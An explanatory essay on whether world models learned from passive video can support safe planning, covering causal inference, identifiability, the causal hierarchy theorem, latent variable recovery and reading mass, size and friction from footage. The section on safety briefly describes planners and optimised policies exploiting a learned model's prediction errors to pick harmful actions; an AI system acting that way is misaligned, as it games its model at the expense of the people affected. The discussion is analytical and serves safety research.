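# Can world models trained only on passive video support safe intervention and planning?

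## What does it mean to plan with a model that has only watched video?

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations or states from past ones. Given half a second of video of a ball rolling across a floor, it predicts the next half second, either as images or as a list of numbers that summarises the scene. Engineers want world models mainly for robots and vehicles, so that a machine can test possible movements on the model before making them in the real world.

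People in the field use the term "world model" loosely. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, who calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". The article also quotes Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start AMI Labs and wants a world model to let an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include both passive models, which learn regularities over time from observations alone, and action-conditioned models, which take a proposed action as input and predict what follows.

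Passive video is any recording that the learner did not influence and that has no record of the actions taken. Nearly all video on the internet is passive. A cooking clip shows a hand closing on a pan, but the file includes no measurement of how hard the hand gripped. That measurement would be an action label, which is a record of the command or movement executed at a given moment. A robot's own log usually has action labels because the robot's computer issued the commands, but a phone video of the same robot has none.

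### Three questions about a cup

When a cup sits near the edge of a kitchen table with somebody's hand beside it, we can ask three questions: what happens next, what usually follows when somebody in such a scene pushes the cup, and what follows if the agent itself, such as a robot, pushes it. These similar-sounding questions can have very different answers.

Passive video teaches the answer to "what happens next?" directly. That answer is an average over everything the people on film tend to do:

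P(next) = Σ P(action) × P(next | action)

The sum runs over the possible actions, and P(action) reflects the behaviour policy, the rule by which the people filmed chose what to do. If people in kitchens mostly leave cups alone or drink from them, the model will predict a cup that stays put or rises towards a mouth. Video determines the left side of the equation but not the two separate factors on the right, because nobody recorded the actions.

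The answer to "What usually follows a push?" is an observational prediction, P(fall | push). To estimate it, we find the clips that contain a push and count how many end with a cup on the floor.

Predicting what happens if the agent pushes a cup requires an interventional probability, P(fall | do(push)), where do(push) means that the push is set from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. This can differ greatly from P(fall | push), the frequency of falls among pushes in the video. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the tables are wet in a way the camera cannot detect. A pushed cup falls 1 time in 100 on a dry table and 40 times in 100 on a wet one. The people in the recordings can feel the water, so they lift cups on wet tables instead of pushing them. Every recorded push is therefore on a dry table, and P(fall | push) is 1 per cent. A robot that pushes without checking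 will encounter a wet table half the time, so its cups will fall about 20 times in 100. The video is accurate, but more of it would not correct the estimate, because it would still show pushes only on dry tables.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The water on the table is a confounder, a common cause of an action and its apparent outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard notation for such cases, the structural causal model. It lists variables and gives each one a rule for how its direct causes and chance determine its value. In the kitchen, chance determines whether the table is wet. Wetness and habit determine whether a person pushes. The push, the wetness and further chance determine whether the cup falls. To work out do(push), one replaces the rule that normally produces pushes with "push" and leaves every other rule unchanged.

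Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, usually called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers P(fall | push), which can be estimated by counting how often the cup falls in clips that show a push. Doing covers P(fall | do(push)), the probability that the cup falls if someone intervenes to push it. Imagining covers questions about a particular past event, such as whether a cup that fell after a push would have stayed up if nobody had touched it. To answer that, we infer from the fall what was probably true of that particular table, then apply the same rules without the push. Each level requires more than the one below it, and in general, questions about doing can't be answered from observational data alone, however much there is.

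In general, but not always. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. Let the camera pick up the water, and let people sometimes push cups on wet tables too. Now one can count the falls on wet and dry tables separately, weight each count by how common such tables are, and arrive at the robot's 20 per cent without any robot. This works only on the assumption that no further hidden cause is at work, and the video cannot certify that assumption. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, states the point for world models at large: passive prediction does not identify how a system would evolve under other actions unless somebody adds assumptions or interventions. (Kim uses the word "counterfactual" for this, though a question about an action not yet taken sits at Pearl's level of doing.)

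### One turn of the planning cycle

A planner is a procedure that compares candidate actions by their predicted outcomes and picks one. Every prediction it needs is therefore interventional. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, sets out the usual arrangement, which control engineers had in an early form by 1962. For a robot arm whose task is to get the cup to the middle of the table, one turn might go like this:

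1. The camera takes a picture, and an encoder turns it into a summary of the current state.
2. The planner proposes candidate action sequences, say 200 of them, each made of five small hand movements.
3. For each candidate, the world model predicts the state after the first movement, then feeds that prediction back in to predict the state after the next, and so on to the end.
4. A task cost measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. Guardrail costs add a penalty for anything forbidden along the way, such as a cup tipping over.
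5. The robot executes the first movement of the cheapest sequence and throws the rest away. Then it takes a new picture and starts again.

Discarding four movements out of five makes sense because the model built each later prediction on an earlier one, and a new picture replaces the guess with a fact. But this also makes the model harder to judge. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of video world models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, that frequent replanning can hide a poor scorer, because the robot keeps getting the chance to correct itself.

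A purely passive model has no action input, so it predicts the same future from the current state whichever of the 200 action sequences the planner is considering. All 200 get the same score, and the planner can do no better than pick one at random. Generating many different futures doesn't help much. One of them may well show the cup arriving at the middle of the table, but the video contains no motor commands, and the hand moving the cup may belong to somebody else.

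Planning requires actions, and passive video doesn't record them, so they have to come from somewhere else. A robot's log can provide action labels. An inverse dynamics model, which in Zhu's account predicts the action behind an observed transition, could in principle fill in the missing labels, although someone normally has to train it on labelled examples first. The world model can also learn a latent action, a variable that stands for the unrecorded action between two frames, but using it to control a robot still requires learning which motor commands match which values of that variable.

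The question in the title has a strict reading and a loose one. On the strict reading, the model learns only from passive video, with no action labels at any stage. On the loose reading, it learns mostly from video but also from a modest amount of action data. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) reports the best-known result of the loose kind, a robot planner trained on over a million hours of internet video plus less than 62 hours of robot data. This result supports only the loose claim, though a headline about a robot that "learned from video" can easily be read as support for the strict one.

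*CLAW* (2026) comes closer to the strict reading, learning a world model and latent actions together from unlabelled video. It reports that its main limitation, which other video world models share, is that the model learns what transitions look like but not which ones are permitted, so it can generate futures that the environment would never produce. According to the paper, fixing this probably requires interaction. This is a problem for planning because a planner may well give the best score to an impossible future, such as one in which the cup glides through the teapot to its goal.

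### What "safe" has to mean

LeCun argues for world models partly on grounds of safety. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he calls acting without being able to predict the consequences "a very bad way to produce an action" and adds that it might be dangerous. That seems right, but it makes prediction necessary for safety, not sufficient.

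A planner counts as safe here if the actions it selects do limited harm, including rare or irreversible harm. Good average prediction does not ensure this, because developers usually measure it over recorded situations, while the planner searches for the candidate with the best predicted outcome. Suppose the model is right about 199 of the 200 sequences and wrongly predicts that the last one is quick and harmless. Its accuracy is 99.5 per cent, but the planner may choose the last sequence because of that mistake. Wu and colleagues describe the same effect in policies (rules for choosing actions) that developers optimise inside learned environments. These policies can exploit the model's errors, particularly once their behaviour leaves the range of the training data. The guardrail penalties offer no independent protection, because the planner computes them from predicted states and so applies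 no penalty for a fall that the model fails to predict.

Rare events make the problem worse. Wu and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian, who may wait, cross after the car has passed, or step into its path. A video model can render the third case convincingly without giving it a reliable probability, which a driver needs. Averages can also hide serious harm. Regret, the usual measure of decisions, is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one available, and a planner can have low average regret over a thousand cups and still tip boiling water over a child once. Wu and colleagues also say that even perfect predictions of how the world will change would not determine which changes are acceptable to the people in it. They ask instead for "justified reliance", which means stated limits on where the system operates, a running check of predictions against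 what happens, and a fallback when the two differ.

### How much can watching supply?

LeCun is the best-known advocate of learning by observation. In a preview of his research programme that Meta AI published years before AMI Labs, he said that humans and animals seem to learn enormous amounts of background knowledge by observing, with an "incomprehensibly small amount of interactions". His favourite argument compares the visual data a child receives with the text that trains a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and some 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry about a byte per second, for a total of roughly 10^14 bytes. The training text amounts to about the same, and a person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through it. He says children learn about gravity and motion from the visual data without any labels, as reported in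 The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

LeCun favors models that predict a summary of the scene and leave out details nobody can predict. If a bottle is dropped, for example, anyone can predict that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each droplet will go. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) cites astronomy as a precedent for learning from observation alone, since people can predict the planets' paths without being able to influence them. This is a reasonable precedent, but astronomy is a somewhat easier case than a kitchen, where a person may choose what to do based on something the video doesn't show, such as whether the table feels wet.

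In his slides, LeCun requires world models to be action-conditioned and lists video generation systems among the things a world model should not be, so it would be unfair to attribute the strict reading to him. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, say that systems based purely on observation struggle to tell correlation from causation, and that these systems' representations are not tied to the agent's ability to act. Learning by action, however, can take a huge number of trials to master a simple task. They propose a machine that switches between the two modes, and hope that a robot built this way could learn from videos of humans and its own play, without any recordings of people steering it by hand.

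They note in their paper that even newborns are not passive observers, because they turn their eyes and attention towards faces and speech. This weakens the arithmetic about the four-year-old, whose 10^14 bytes are in large part what the child saw while choosing where to look and, before long, what to grab. The number measures how much data comes in through the eyes, but not how much the child would still have learned by only watching somebody else's recording.

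Wu and colleagues write that scaling world models "needs interventions, not just more clips". They grant that passive video exposes a model to a wider range of scenes, but they think it leaves hidden state, physical causes, the meaning of actions, and the probabilities of outcomes undetermined. They want data in which somebody deliberately changed one thing and recorded the result. In one of their examples, a ball is released twice at the same speed under two gravity settings, with the camera and background held fixed, so any difference in its path must come from gravity. They also want interventions on the model itself, including adversarial policies that search for its failures.

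Both camps want some action data, but they disagree about its purpose. In LeCun's view, a small amount of interaction connects an already good model of the world to a set of motors. If that is right, the amount should stay small even as the tasks get harder. According to the survey, interventions fill gaps that video leaves open however much of it there is, so the need for them should grow with the number of situations in which people want to trust the plan.

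## What can watching reveal about cause and effect?

Suppose a camera films an office lobby for a year. A lamp beside the lift door is always on when the door is open and off when it is shut, and each state takes up half the film. A robot now needs to get through the door, and it can reach the lamp's switch. Whether flipping the switch would open the door depends on wiring that the camera can't see.

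Perhaps a hidden controller tosses a fair coin every minute and sends the result to both the lamp and the door. Or perhaps it sends the result only to the lamp, and the lamp's circuit drives the door.

| | Hidden controller drives both | Lamp's circuit drives the door |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, door open (share of film) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lamp off, door shut (share of film) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(open \| lamp on) | 1 | 1 |
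| P(open \| do(lamp on)) | 0.5 | 1 |

The last row follows from Pearl's recipe, which replaces the lamp's rule with "on" and leaves every other rule unchanged. If a basement controller sets the door, it still does so by coin toss, so the door is open half the time whatever the robot does to the lamp. If the lamp's circuit drives the door, the door opens every time the robot turns the lamp on.

The two films have identical statistics, so a learner gets the same information from either. A bigger network or a second year of film would not change this.

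### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl asserted a gap between seeing and doing in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), and Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved it as a theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). The level of doing would "collapse" into the level of seeing if every structural causal model with the same visible variables and observational probabilities as the true system also matched it on every interventional probability. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the systems in which any level collapses into a lower one have measure zero, which means that someone who picked a system at random from any smooth distribution would have probability 0 of picking one of them.

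The result is stronger for seeing and doing, because that collapse never happens. If the visible variables depend on one another, we can always write a rival model in which one hidden variable sets all of them and none affects any other. The basement controller is an example of this. If the visible variables are independent, a rival can contain an effect that doesn't show up in the data. In one of the paper's examples, treatment and recovery are uncorrelated, but treating everyone could leave the recovery rate at 1/2 or raise it to 3/4, depending on which of two models is true.

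So the theorem means that no method can correctly answer every question about interventions from observational data alone, however much data it has. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this was "no causes in, no causes out".

Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, since much of their field consists of finding modest assumptions under which observational data are enough to answer a causal question. The theorem also sets no minimum on how far the rival model's answers must differ from the truth, and it ignores plausibility. A rival in which some hidden cause moves both the bat and the ball, and the bat has no effect on the ball, counts the same as any other.

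*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) derives a minimum error for one kind of hidden cause. The paper studies language-model agents, but the mathematics also applies to video. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, even the best observational predictor has an average squared error under intervention of at least the square of the bias that the hidden cause introduces. More observational data can't lower this minimum. When a model uses its predictions as inputs to later ones, the bias travels along the causal paths, which can amplify, weaken or cancel it.

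Causal conclusions from video then depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the video. Similarly, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that any assumption strong enough to license general inferences from experiments to counterfactuals is statistically unverifiable, even with unlimited ideal experiments.

### Arrows and clocks

Even a video that shows every relevant variable may not reveal the direction of cause and effect. Suppose a signal runs along a row of three indicator lights. The first light it reaches is on half the time, and each of the others copies the light before it nine times in ten. The film shows that the left and right lights tend to match, and that once the middle light is known, the left one gives no further information about the right. These and all the other probabilities in the film are the same whichever way the signal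 runs. But forcing the left light on makes the right one come on with probability 0.82 if the signal runs rightwards (two faithful copies or two errors, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.5 if it runs leftwards. Bareinboim and colleagues use this pair of models, in algebraic form, to show that independence patterns alone cannot support causal inference.

Two causal diagrams are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. This means they link the same pairs of variables and agree on every place where two unlinked causes share a common effect. Suppose either of two buttons rings a bell, and people press them independently. The presses are unrelated overall but become related once we know the bell rang, because if nobody pressed the left button, somebody must have pressed the right. Neither of the signal chains produces that pattern. A learner can therefore work out the direction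 of some arrows from video alone, provided there are no hidden common causes and no effects that cancel exactly.

With stronger assumptions, observational data can determine the direction of more causal links. Ibeling and Icard mention that such data determine the whole model if every mechanism is linear, the noise is not Gaussian and no common cause is hidden. Fitting a line in both directions then shows which variable is the cause, because the leftover error is independent of the supposed cause only in the true direction.

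Video has an advantage over a table of data because its frames are in order. Effects don't precede causes, so if the left light always changes a quarter of a second before the middle one, the middle light isn't causing the left one to change. If no hidden factor affects both lights, we can conclude that the left light is causing the middle one to change.

Timing can't rule out a hidden common cause, such as a controller in the basement. The controller might signal the lamp first and the door half a second later, so the lamp would reliably change before the door without affecting it, much as a falling barometer precedes a storm. Frame rate also limits what timing can show. At 30 frames a second, a cause and its effect can look simultaneous if they are less than 33 milliseconds apart. Resani and Shi (2026) encountered this limit even with full control of the simulator in *Do-JEPA*, a method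 for training world models on simulated interventions. The observation rate determined whether their model could recover which object acts directly on which, or only which objects an effect eventually reaches.

### When the hidden cause also picks the action

Hidden causes are especially awkward for planning, because they may have influenced whoever chose the recorded actions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic where doctors give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everybody else. Younger patients recover more easily, and at any given age A works at least as well as B. With one choice of the example's free parameter, the records show that nobody on A recovers, against 37.5 per cent of those on B. Yet giving everybody A would cure 40 per cent of patients, while giving everybody B would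 cure 30 per cent. A planner that relied on these records without data on age would therefore choose the worse treatment.

The same introduction gives the example of a shop whose daily log records whether the shelf is full and whether the manager reordered. The log omits an operational error that, on nine days in ten, reverses the manager's decision and also affects the profit and the next day's stock. In the log, an empty shelf with no reorder is full the next day 10 per cent of the time. When a machine imposes "no reorder" on an empty shelf, the figure is 82 per cent. The figures differ because, when the shelf is empty, the manager does not reorder only on days without an error, while the machine prevents reordering on all days.

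In that log, every action in every state earns an average profit of 0.1, so a planner fitted to it has no reason to prefer one action over another. When the machine imposes the action, one option earns 0.82 and the other 0.18. Over the long run, with later profits discounted, the manager makes 1 and the best automated policy makes 8.2. The example is artificial, since the best policy reorders only when the shelf is already full. But the log contains the visible state and the action, which is more than passive video offers, and the prediction is still wrong by a factor of eight.

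When an agent receives only observations that depend on an underlying state, engineers call the problem a partially observable decision process. Memory helps with some of these problems. In another of the introduction's examples, the right second treatment depends on the patient's condition at the first visit. A policy that uses only the patient's present condition succeeds half the time, and one that has a record of the first visit always succeeds. A long memory likewise helps a video model when a cereal box hides a cup that was in view ten seconds ago. No amount of memory would help with the shopkeeper's errors, because they never appeared in the log.

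### What assumptions can buy

If every common cause is visible, the remedy is the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Here x is the action, y is the outcome and z is the visible circumstances. This formula gave the robot's 20 per cent for the cup (20.5 before rounding) by weighting the wet and dry tables. Ordinary counting uses P(z | x) instead of P(z).

For the formula to work, z must include all the common causes and nothing that the action itself changes. Every action must also occur in every circumstance. In the clinic, adjustment would fail even if the records included ages, because no young patient received A and so there is no data to estimate the term for young patients on A. Similarly, a sharper camera might record more of the common causes, but the people on film must also have varied their actions enough in each circumstance.

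When some common causes are hidden, only some causal questions can be answered, even with a known causal diagram. Bareinboim (2025) describes the general procedure as an engine that takes a question, a set of assumptions and the data, and determines whether the answer can be computed. If the diagram is known and no common causes are hidden, the answer can always be computed. The 2020 paper gives an example where the answer can't be computed although the diagram is fully known, including the fact that a hidden cause links action and outcome. Two models fit the diagram and the data perfectly, but the probability of the outcome under intervention is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

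Passive video can help reveal cause and effect when it captures a natural experiment, an event that sets the cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a cleaner in the lobby occasionally knocks the lamp's switch on with a mop handle. If the door opened after every one of 20 such knocks, the basement controller would be a poor explanation, since the chance of its coin agreeing all 20 times is about one in a million. But if the cleaner tends to knock the switch while squeezing through the open door with a bucket, the 20 knocks prove very little, and nothing in the pixels marks a knock as accidental.

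An instrument is a weaker cousin of the natural experiment. It changes how often people take the action without dictating it, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the action. Say that a ringing phone makes people shove cups aside instead of lifting them, and that phones ring regardless of whether tables are wet. In invented figures, people push 20 per cent of cups when the phone is silent and 60 per cent when it rings, and the share of all cups that fall goes from 0.2 to 8.4 per cent. Dividing the change in falls by the change in pushes gives the effect:

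(8.4% − 0.2%) / (60% − 20%) = 20.5%

This is the right answer for a robot that never sees the water. It is exact here because the phone affected people at wet and dry tables alike, and because lifted cups never fall in this kitchen. In general, the ratio gives the effect only among people whose behaviour the instrument changed, and only if the ringing never discouraged anyone from pushing. The method also requires someone to think of using the phone and to defend the claim that ringing doesn't startle people into dropping cups.

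With no such help, the data still confine the answer to a range:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

In the cases where people took action x, imposing x would have changed nothing, so we know how those turned out. In the other cases, imposing x could have led to any outcome. For the lamp, the range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the two wirings give exactly those two values. If people push the cup at every dry table and never at a wet one, the chance that an imposed push ends in a fall lies between 0.5 and 50.5 per cent.

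A cautious planner could score each action by the worst end of its range. But the width of the range is 1 − P(x), so the rarer an action is in the video, the less we can learn from the video about imposing it. For an action that never appears in the video, the range runs from 0 to 1. Such a planner would refuse nearly everything unusual, which is safe in a sense but not very useful in a robot.

### Pixels are not causal variables

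So far the film has come with labels such as "lamp" and "door", but a real video is a grid of pixel values. Individual pixels are poor candidates for causes because switching on the lamp changes thousands of them at once, and the closest one could come to changing a single pixel is to mark the lens, which changes nothing in the scene. A learner has to find the variables before it can learn how they affect one another.

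The hierarchy theorem still applies when the frames are compressed into a few high-level variables. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version for variables built from lower-level ones. It shows that, in all cases except a set of measure zero, a high-level model can match everything observed at the low level and still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly.

Finding the variables is itself hard. The classic approach, independent component analysis, assumes that the data are a mixture of independent sources and tries to separate them. It works well when the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, as when separating two voices recorded by two microphones. But a camera mixes its sources nonlinearly. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) proved that without further constraints, the nonlinear problem always has many solutions,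 so independence alone cannot identify the original sources.

For two measurements, their construction replaces the first with its percentile, and the second with its percentile among cases that share the same value of the first. The two resulting numbers are independent, whatever produced the data. Starting with the second measurement generally gives a different pair that is also independent. A learner therefore can't use independence to determine which pair, if either, corresponds to things in the world.

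Twenty years later, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for the neural networks then supposed to discover such factors by themselves. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and tuning seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they had no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

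A planner compares motor commands, and a model whose summary of the scene mixes separate quantities together can still predict correctly where each command leads, if its training data included commands. The mixing does harm when an engineer wants to set a limit on one quantity, such as the tilt of a cup, or when one mechanism changes and the others don't.

Both impossibility results treat the data as unordered images, but video also records how things change over time. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2017), in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, trained a network to distinguish real pairs of consecutive observations from pairs with the times scrambled. They proved that this recovers the sources, up to their order and a rescaling of each, if the sources evolve independently and their dependence over time is non-Gaussian. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Nonlinear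 Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, found that the position and size of objects in natural videos mostly change very little from frame to frame and occasionally change a lot. This pattern is also enough to identify independent factors.

Independence over time is a strong assumption, since objects in a kitchen move one another. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data*, allowed variables to influence one another after a delay. Their guarantees still require that no variable affects another within a single time step, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the state can be recovered from what the camera records. The last condition fails when objects are occluded or when water doesn't show up on video.

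All of these methods fail in the lobby example, because a lamp and a door that always switch together look like one factor with two appearances, and no amount of temporal structure will separate them.

Interventions can help a learner identify causal variables from image sequences. In *CITRIS*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) gave a learner image sequences of a scene under repeated intervention, with a list of which variables were targeted at each step but not the values they were set to. They proved that the learner can recover the part of each variable that the interventions affect, provided that influences take at least one time step and the interventions on one variable don't always coincide with those on another. A follow-up by the same group allowed instantaneous effects but required interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes. Another, *BISCUIT* (2023), replaced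 the list of targets with a record of a robot's actions, such as where it clicked in a simulated kitchen. Such a record is far more realistic to have than a list of targets, but it is still a set of action labels, which passive video lacks.

Resani and Shi show that ordinary prediction can fail badly at identifying what an action directly affects. Their simulated system has four objects in a ring and three irrelevant variables that move with the action during training because of a hidden context. One model had to choose a single variable through which the action enters the system, and it chose an irrelevant one in every test case. They then ran the simulator twice from the same saved state, with and without the action, and trained the model on labels taken from the immediate difference between the runs. After this training, it found the right object in 99.95 per cent of cases. Low prediction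 error was not evidence of success, since the model with the lowest error had no representation of where the action entered. The method requires returning to exactly the same state, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

### What robust behaviour requires

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a planner can't act well without causal knowledge. If an agent keeps its regret low across a large enough set of changes to its environment, its behaviour contains an approximate causal model of that environment, which an outsider could extract. The model is exact when regret is zero, and for small regrets its error grows in proportion to the regret.

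The extraction finds the point at which the agent switches from one choice to the other. In the lobby example, an agent chooses between the lift, which gives a reward of 1 if the door is open and 0 if it isn't, and the stairs, which always give 0.4. We tell the agent that somebody has forced the lamp on, and that a technician has locked the door with probability q. The lift's expected reward is then (1 − q) × P(open | do(lamp on)). As q rises from zero, an optimal agent switches to the stairs at q = 0.6 in the building where the lamp's circuit drives the door, and at q = 0.2 in the building with the controller. Anyone who knows the q at which the agent switches can therefore calculate the interventional probability, although the agent never stated it.

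The theorem's assumptions are fairly demanding. The agent must learn what has changed before it decides, and the changes must include every mixture of interventions that alter one variable at a time. The best decision must also differ between environments, since otherwise the same decision would always work. Even then, the theorem holds only for almost all environments and covers only the variables that affect the payoff. The assumption that causes the most trouble for robotics is that the agent's decision doesn't affect those variables. This is reasonable for someone choosing the stairs, but not for a robot pushing a cup. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that do change their surroundings. It shows that in a fully observed environment, an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of how that environment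 responds to its actions.

Neither theorem explains how an agent could acquire such a model, and the lobby example shows that watching may not be enough. Suppose the technician locks the door with probability 0.4. With the lamp forced on, the lift is worth 0.6 if the lamp's circuit drives the door and 0.3 if the controller does, while the stairs are worth 0.4 in both cases. The agent can't tell from the film which of the two buildings it is in. Compared with the better option, taking the lift loses 0.1 in the controller's building, and taking the stairs loses 0.2 in the other. The agent can reduce its largest expected loss to about 0.07 by choosing at random, with the lift twice as likely as the stairs, but more film can't reduce that loss to zero.

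## Which physical properties can be read from video?

A year of film couldn't settle how the door works because an electrician could have wired the lobby in many ways. A rolling ball's motion is much more constrained because it obeys Newton's laws, so a learner that assumes those laws can infer the properties behind the movement on film. Today's video models may not have learned such laws, but even someone who knows them perfectly can't infer every property from film.

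### Mass

By Newton's second law, the force on an object equals its mass times its acceleration, F = ma. Video shows positions over time, and from these we can calculate accelerations, but it shows neither forces nor masses. Now multiply every mass and every force in a scene by the same number k:

a = F / m = kF / km

If every mass and every force in a scene is multiplied by the same number, the accelerations don't change, so objects that start in the same places with the same velocities follow the same paths. For example, a film of two 1 kg carts joined by a spring would match, frame for frame, a film of two 2 kg carts joined by a spring twice as stiff. Passive motion therefore gives ratios of masses at best.

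A collision gives such a ratio. Suppose a red ball rolling at 3 m/s strikes a white ball at rest, and they leave in the same direction, red at 1 m/s and white at 4 m/s. Their total momentum (mass times velocity) is the same before and after:

m_red × 3 = m_red × 1 + m_white × 4, so m_red / m_white = 2

In the collision, the red ball lost half as much speed as the white one gained, so it is twice as heavy. We can't work out the actual masses from this, since they could be 2 kg and 1 kg or 200 g and 100 g. We can compare the speed changes in pixels per frame instead of metres per second, as long as both balls are the same distance from the camera.

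Free fall reveals less about mass because the only force is the object's weight, mg, so the acceleration is mg / m = g, and a marble and a cannonball fall at the same rate. With air resistance, a feather falls more slowly than a coin, and someone who knows an object's size and shape could estimate its mass from its terminal speed. But the estimate also requires the density of air, which is known from sources other than the video.

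Fazeli, Tedrake and Rodriguez (2017), in *Identifiability Analysis of Planar Rigid-Body Frictional Contact*, showed that an observer watching a falling object hit the floor can determine only the ratio of its mass to its moment of inertia (its resistance to spinning) and the ratio of the contact forces to its mass, even with perfect measurements of the motion. If a known force also acts on the object during the contact, the observer can determine the mass, moment of inertia and contact forces separately. Gu and Yan (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Closure*, showed the same thing for simulated linkages driven by a motor. Motion alone did not determine the overall scale of the masses, but with known geometry and a calibrated torque, they recovered the masses to about one part in a million.

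A model can predict where the balls will roll without the missing factor k, but a robot needs k to choose a force, because 10 newtons accelerates a 1 kg ball twice as much as a 2 kg ball. If collisions on film link all the objects in a scene, they share the same k, and a single push of known strength is enough to find it. LeCun expects a small amount of interaction to fill this kind of gap.

### Size and friction

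A 10 cm cup one metre from a camera looks as tall as a 20 cm jug two metres away. An object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance from the camera, so a single camera would record the same video of a scene and of a copy in which everything is twice as large, twice as far away and moving twice as fast.

Gravity can break the tie, because it doesn't double along with everything else. An object that falls from rest covers ½gt², which is 4.9 metres in the first second. Suppose a cup falls for 0.4 seconds, and so drops 78 cm, and crosses 314 pixels on the way. Each pixel then represents 2.5 mm at that distance, and if the cup is 40 pixels tall, it is 10 cm tall. In general,

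metres per pixel = g / (acceleration in pixels per second squared)

Bieler, Günel and colleagues (2019) derived this relation in *Gravity as a Reference for Estimating a Person's Height from Video* and applied it to people jumping. The camera must be still, but its focal length and distance from the person can be unknown, because the one factor combines both. Their average error in height was 3.9 cm on jumps, compared with 6.5 cm for an earlier method that guessed height from appearance. A swinging object can also give the scale, since a pendulum that takes one second to swing there and back must be about 25 cm long.

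All this depends on the frame rate. If somebody has slowed the clip to half speed without saying so, the cup seems to fall for 0.8 seconds, and the same calculation gives a cup height of 40 cm.

Sliding friction needs the same two measurements, length and time. On a level table, friction slows an object with a force of μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient. Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of μg, so

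μ = deceleration / g

A book that leaves somebody's hand at 2 m/s and slides one metre before stopping has decelerated at 2 m/s², so its coefficient of friction, μ, is about 0.2. Overestimating every length by a factor of two doubles the estimate of μ, and getting the frame rate wrong by a factor of two changes it by a factor of four. But if something falls in the same clip, at the same distance from the camera as a book sliding across the view, we can divide the book's deceleration in pixels by the falling object's acceleration in pixels. The length scale and frame rate cancel, and the result is μ.

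The calculation also assumes that we know g, because the deceleration determines only the product μg, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhysResponse*. The same deceleration on the Moon would imply a friction coefficient of about 1.2.

Video of an object that doesn't slide gives only a lower limit on its friction. A box at rest on a 20-degree slope must have a coefficient of static friction of at least 0.36 (the tangent of 20 degrees), unless it is glued down. *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (2017) shows that the motion before and after some impacts isn't enough to estimate friction.

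Even acting on an object doesn't always separate its physical properties. *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties* (2020) reports that slow pushes reveal the product of mass and friction but neither one alone. The product is enough to predict how the object will move under further slow pushes, but not enough for a robot that has to lift it, because a heavy box on a smooth floor can take the same force to push as a light one on a rough floor.

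*Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) describes a more dangerous case of this kind, in which a robot has only pushed a loaded lift upwards. If the load weighs 50 newtons and friction is 10, raising the lift slowly takes 60 newtons. The simplest model that fits this treats all 60 as friction, and it predicts the correct force whenever the lift goes up. To lower the lift slowly, the robot should apply an upward force of 40 newtons, because friction now supports part of the load, but the model predicts that it needs a downward push of 60. The robot's feedback control corrects the mistake only after the lift has dropped. Data from movement in both directions would have distinguished the load from friction.

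### Getting the numbers out of real footage

Some physical properties can be measured from video without knowing its scale or playback speed. One is a ball's bounciness, the ratio of its speed just after impact to its speed just before. This equals the square root of the ratio of bounce height to drop height, so a ball that falls one metre and bounces back to 64 cm has a bounciness of 0.8.

In *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared formulas of this kind with large video models. They tracked the ball's height to estimate bounciness, fitted a curve to the object's path as seen from above to estimate friction, and measured how fast a poured liquid spread to estimate viscosity. They also trained small read-out networks on simulated clips with known answers to extract the same quantities from two frozen video models, V-JEPA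 2 and the video generator DynamiCrafter.

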